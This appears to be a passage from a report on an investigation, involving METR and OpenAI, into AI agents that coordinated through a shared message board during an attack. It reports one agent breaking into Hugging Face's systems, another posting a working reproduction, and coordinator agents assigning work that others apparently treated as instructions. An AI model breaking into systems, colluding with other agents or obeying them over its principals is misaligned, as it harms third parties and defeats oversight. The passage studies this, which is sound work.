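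The agents' messages explain the timing of the attack better than their weights or tasks do. Agents had been using the main board since July 8, but the attack spread on July 11, after one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another posted a working reproduction. Participation among agents on the board then rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent. A few agents acted as coordinators. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents may have treated these requests as instructions.

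Shared weights may have made the agents' messages easier to understand. Agents often understood extremely short messages immediately, and METR suggests that similar models working on similar tasks already shared much of the context. Even copies with the same objective have to agree on who does what, and these agents still needed rules for claiming work and vetoing risky steps. Their coordination sometimes broke down into conflict.

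The investigators could not separate these explanations experimentally. METR's data covered only agents that had used the board, not the many thousands that hadn't, so there was no comparison group with the same weights and tasks but no messages. The investigators also could not run the main model themselves. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyze about 1,300 very long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information and withheld some details of how it trained the main model, so the published account doesn't show whether training rewarded agents for their own results or for the group's.

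New experiments could vary one factor at a time, by replacing some agents with another developer's model or by blocking the agents' messages. The most informative change would be to let only one agent pass. Sharing a working trick would then lower an agent's own chance of success, which it did not do in the July tasks.
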